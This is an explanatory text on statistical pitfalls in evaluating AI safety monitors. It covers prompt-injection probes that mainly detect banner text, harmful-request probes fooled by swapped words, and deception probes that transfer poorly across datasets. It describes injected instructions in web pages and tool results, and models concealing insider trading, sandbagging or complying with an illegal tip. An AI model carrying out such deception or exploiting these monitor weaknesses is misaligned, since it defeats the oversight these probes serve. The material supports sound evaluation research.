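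The team applied both versions of the bootstrap to simulated comparisons between a model that matched the raters and a copy with noise added to 30% of its responses. With 5,000 ratings in total, the smallest *p*-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.045 when the bootstrap kept track of raters and 0.019 when it didn't. For all seven measures that reached significance both ways, the smallest *p*-value was higher when the bootstrap tracked raters. With noise in only 20% of responses, the difference in accuracy never reached significance with raters tracked, even with 50,000 ratings. Each of these *p*-values is the lowest over many numbers of raters per item, so the pattern is better evidence than any single value.

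Crowdsourced data often come in batches, in which a small group of people rates the same 20 comments. On a dataset of 107,620 social media comments, the number of ratings needed to find a difference rose from 500 to 2,500 for some measures when the bootstrap resampled whole batches. This analysis requires an identifier for each rater, which public datasets often omit. Resampling only three to five raters has the same weakness as a bootstrap with three to five clusters.

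### A probe that detected banners

A high AUROC on unseen prompts shows that a probe can separate two groups, but the groups may differ in more than the property of interest. Resampling the prompts does not remove these other differences.

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, studied a probe that detects injected instructions, which attackers hide in web pages or tool results that a model reads. They replayed 80 recorded web tasks to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads text and screenshots, and added a banner containing a malicious instruction to the screenshot at one step of each task. They fitted the probe on 48 tasks and tested it on 20, which had 20 steps with a banner and about 200 clean steps. The AUROC was 0.998, with an interval of 0.991 to 1.000.

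The team then put other banners on the same screenshots, in the same place, font and colour, and scored them with the same probe.

| Banner | AUROC against clean steps | AUROC of the malicious banner against this one |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 (0.991–1.000) | |
| Scrambled text of the same length | 0.998 (0.992–1.000) | 0.489 (0.327–0.647) |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 (0.982–1.000) | 0.718 (0.585–0.867) |
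| Coloured box without text | 0.691 (0.598–0.784) | 0.990 (0.970–1.000) |

The probe flagged gibberish as readily as an attack, so it mostly detected text in a banner. It may also have responded somewhat to meaning, because it usually ranked malicious instructions above harmless ones, but that comparison used only five harmless sentences. The interval for scrambled text is wide, and 20 pairs can't rule out a moderate tendency to rank real attacks higher than scrambled ones.

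The bootstrap resampled whole test tasks and held the probe fixed. It showed that the 0.998 score didn't depend much on which of the 20 tasks were in the test, but it didn't measure how much the score would vary with different training tasks. It also couldn't test the probe on gibberish banners, because the original test set had none. Small-sample overfitting doesn't explain the result, since a probe trained on shuffled labels fitted its training data perfectly but scored 0.492 on the test tasks.

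Li and colleagues also hid instructions in the page's underlying text and in tool results, where probes scored only 0.705 and 0.771. A classifier that used four simple numbers, including the prompt's length and its increase over the clean version, scored 1.000 on both. The perfect scores follow from the design, because the increase in length is zero for every clean step and positive for every attack. A monitor in real use would have no clean version to compare with. A classifier using the same four numbers scored 0.614 on banners, which add almost no text, so this control is weak evidence about the banner probe. A better test compared the attacks with harmless text of about the same length. The probes ranked the harmless text above the attack in 70% of tasks for page text and 85% for tool results.

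The team added the controls after seeing the 0.998 result. The study also covers only one model and one set of tasks. A probe study needs controls that each differ from the attack in one respect, with enough examples of each. An interval for attack versus control is then more informative than one for attack versus clean data.

### Words that sound harmful

Probes for harmful requests have a similar weakness. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the activations of seven models to separate harmful prompts from ordinary ones. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets, but a classifier that only counted words and short phrases did almost as well.

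The team then asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful part of each harmful prompt but keep the sentence structure, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these new prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o also rephrased the prompts, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. On the safe part of XSTest, which has questions such as how to kill a Python process, the probes raised false alarms on 40% to 80% of prompts. The probes had learned to detect typical phrasings and alarming words.

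*The Illusion of Intent*, a paper on the ICML website, reports that removing the most predictive words lowered a probe's AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10. Losing those cues alone should have lowered it only to about 0.5. Instead, the probe ranked malicious prompts below harmless ones in over 90% of pairs, so removing the words probably also made the malicious prompts look harmless to the probe. The drop is still strong evidence that the probe relied on vocabulary.

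### Deception probes on other datasets

A probe may also fail on examples from another dataset, even if nobody has tampered with the wording. Wang and colleagues trained a probe on Llama 3.1 70B's activations that was 99.4% accurate on its own dataset but recognised 0.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench.

The best-known probes for deception come from an Apollo Research study by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025). They trained probes on pairs of instructions to be honest or deceptive, and on answers to simple role-playing scenarios. They then tested the probes on settings where Llama 3.3 70B concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a test (sandbagging). *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* reports AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999, but concludes that current performance is "insufficient as a robust defence against deception".

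In August 2026 a forum post described a retest on five smaller models (one to nine billion parameters). Its author reproduced the published AUROCs from Apollo's released scores, then trained new probes on each of three datasets (role-playing, insider trading and sandbagging) and tested them on the other two. The mean AUROC was 0.88 to 0.91 on held-out examples from the same dataset and 0.468 over the 30 transfers to another. In all five models, probes trained on role-playing tended to score sandbagging examples below the others, with AUROCs of 0.157 to 0.273. The other 25 transfers average about 0.52, so these reversals alone don't explain the poor transfer.

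The bootstrap standard errors for the reversed scores were only 0.012 to 0.016, so the reversal wasn't due to which dialogues were in the test set. But these standard errors don't measure how a probe would do on a fourth dataset, and neither do the 30 transfers, which reuse the same three datasets.

There are good reasons not to read the post as a refutation of Apollo's result. It was not peer reviewed and did not test the 70B model. Apollo's 70B model wrote all the responses, so the small models were processing deceptive text rather than generating it. The sandbagging data are multiple-choice answers, while the role-playing data are free dialogue. Probes separated honest from deceptive sandbagging almost perfectly even in the one-billion-parameter model, which suggests a cue in the format. The author later reported that averaging the activations differently changed the result.

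The workshop paper *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) used Apollo's datasets and one of the same models, Llama 3.1 8B. Its role-playing probe read a deeper layer and scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading sets and 0.606 on sandbagging, where the post found 0.157. The reversal is therefore probably specific to the post's setup, but the weak transfer to sandbagging appears in both. Probes trained on each new dataset reached 0.87 to 0.95, so the activations did contain the relevant information, but the role-playing probe had learned a direction that didn't carry over.

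Other evidence on transfer is mixed. Anthropic trained lie detectors on half of a set of lie types, and the AUROC fell from as much as 0.95 on those types to 0.70–0.75 on the rest. But *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black to White Performance Boost*, by Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, reports that Apollo's probe averaged 0.94 over five datasets when trained on the instruction pairs, the training set that generalised best. The forum post didn't use that training set, which may explain part of the disagreement. Heimersheim also worked on the original study, but the poster came out before the retest, and the original team doesn't seem to have published a reply.

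*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs of at least 0.998 at every model size, with nearly the same results for three kinds of probe. The agreement between probes shows that the score doesn't depend on the fitting method, but researchers have to hold out whole datasets to learn whether it depends on the dataset. An interval for performance on a new dataset would require many datasets, because each one would count as a single observation.

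### Prompts that a model has already seen

As Beyer and colleagues warned, training on a public prompt list can make a model look safer than it is. It could also make the model look less safe than it is, if the training text pairs prompts with examples of the bad behaviour and the model becomes more likely to repeat it. Either way, the whole list has been exposed, so a bootstrap interval computed by resampling it doesn't account for the bias.

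In the insider-trading scenario behind some of Apollo's data, a model acting as a stock trader receives an illegal tip. Researchers wrote 200 versions of the prompt with the same meaning, 50 in each of four length groups, and ran each one 100 times per model. A Llama 3 model went along with the insider trading in more than 85% of runs on the published wording and about 1% on much shorter versions. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every version. An interval over the 100 runs would estimate Llama's rate on the published prompt to within about 7 points, but it would be badly wrong for the much shorter versions of the same request.

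This doesn't prove that training exposure caused the difference. The researchers, who presented the work in a forum post, suspect that it did, but violations also rose on new versions of about the same length. Claude 3 Haiku also had its highest rates near the published wording, although Anthropic says its training data ends in August 2023, before the scenario appeared. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that models sometimes answer a benchmark question correctly and fail on a paraphrase, as expected from contamination, but in many other cases do the reverse, so ordinary sensitivity to wording can look like exposure.

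Comparing the published prompt with many paraphrases of the same length helps separate the two. If it were no different from 50 such paraphrases, it would have the highest violation rate of all 51 only about 2% of the time. Testing a whole benchmark for exposure requires new, unpublished prompts that people write to the same instructions. If a model's harmful-response rate were 2% on the published prompts and 10% on the new ones, about 135 prompts of each kind would detect the gap with 80% power. Detecting a smaller gap would take many more.
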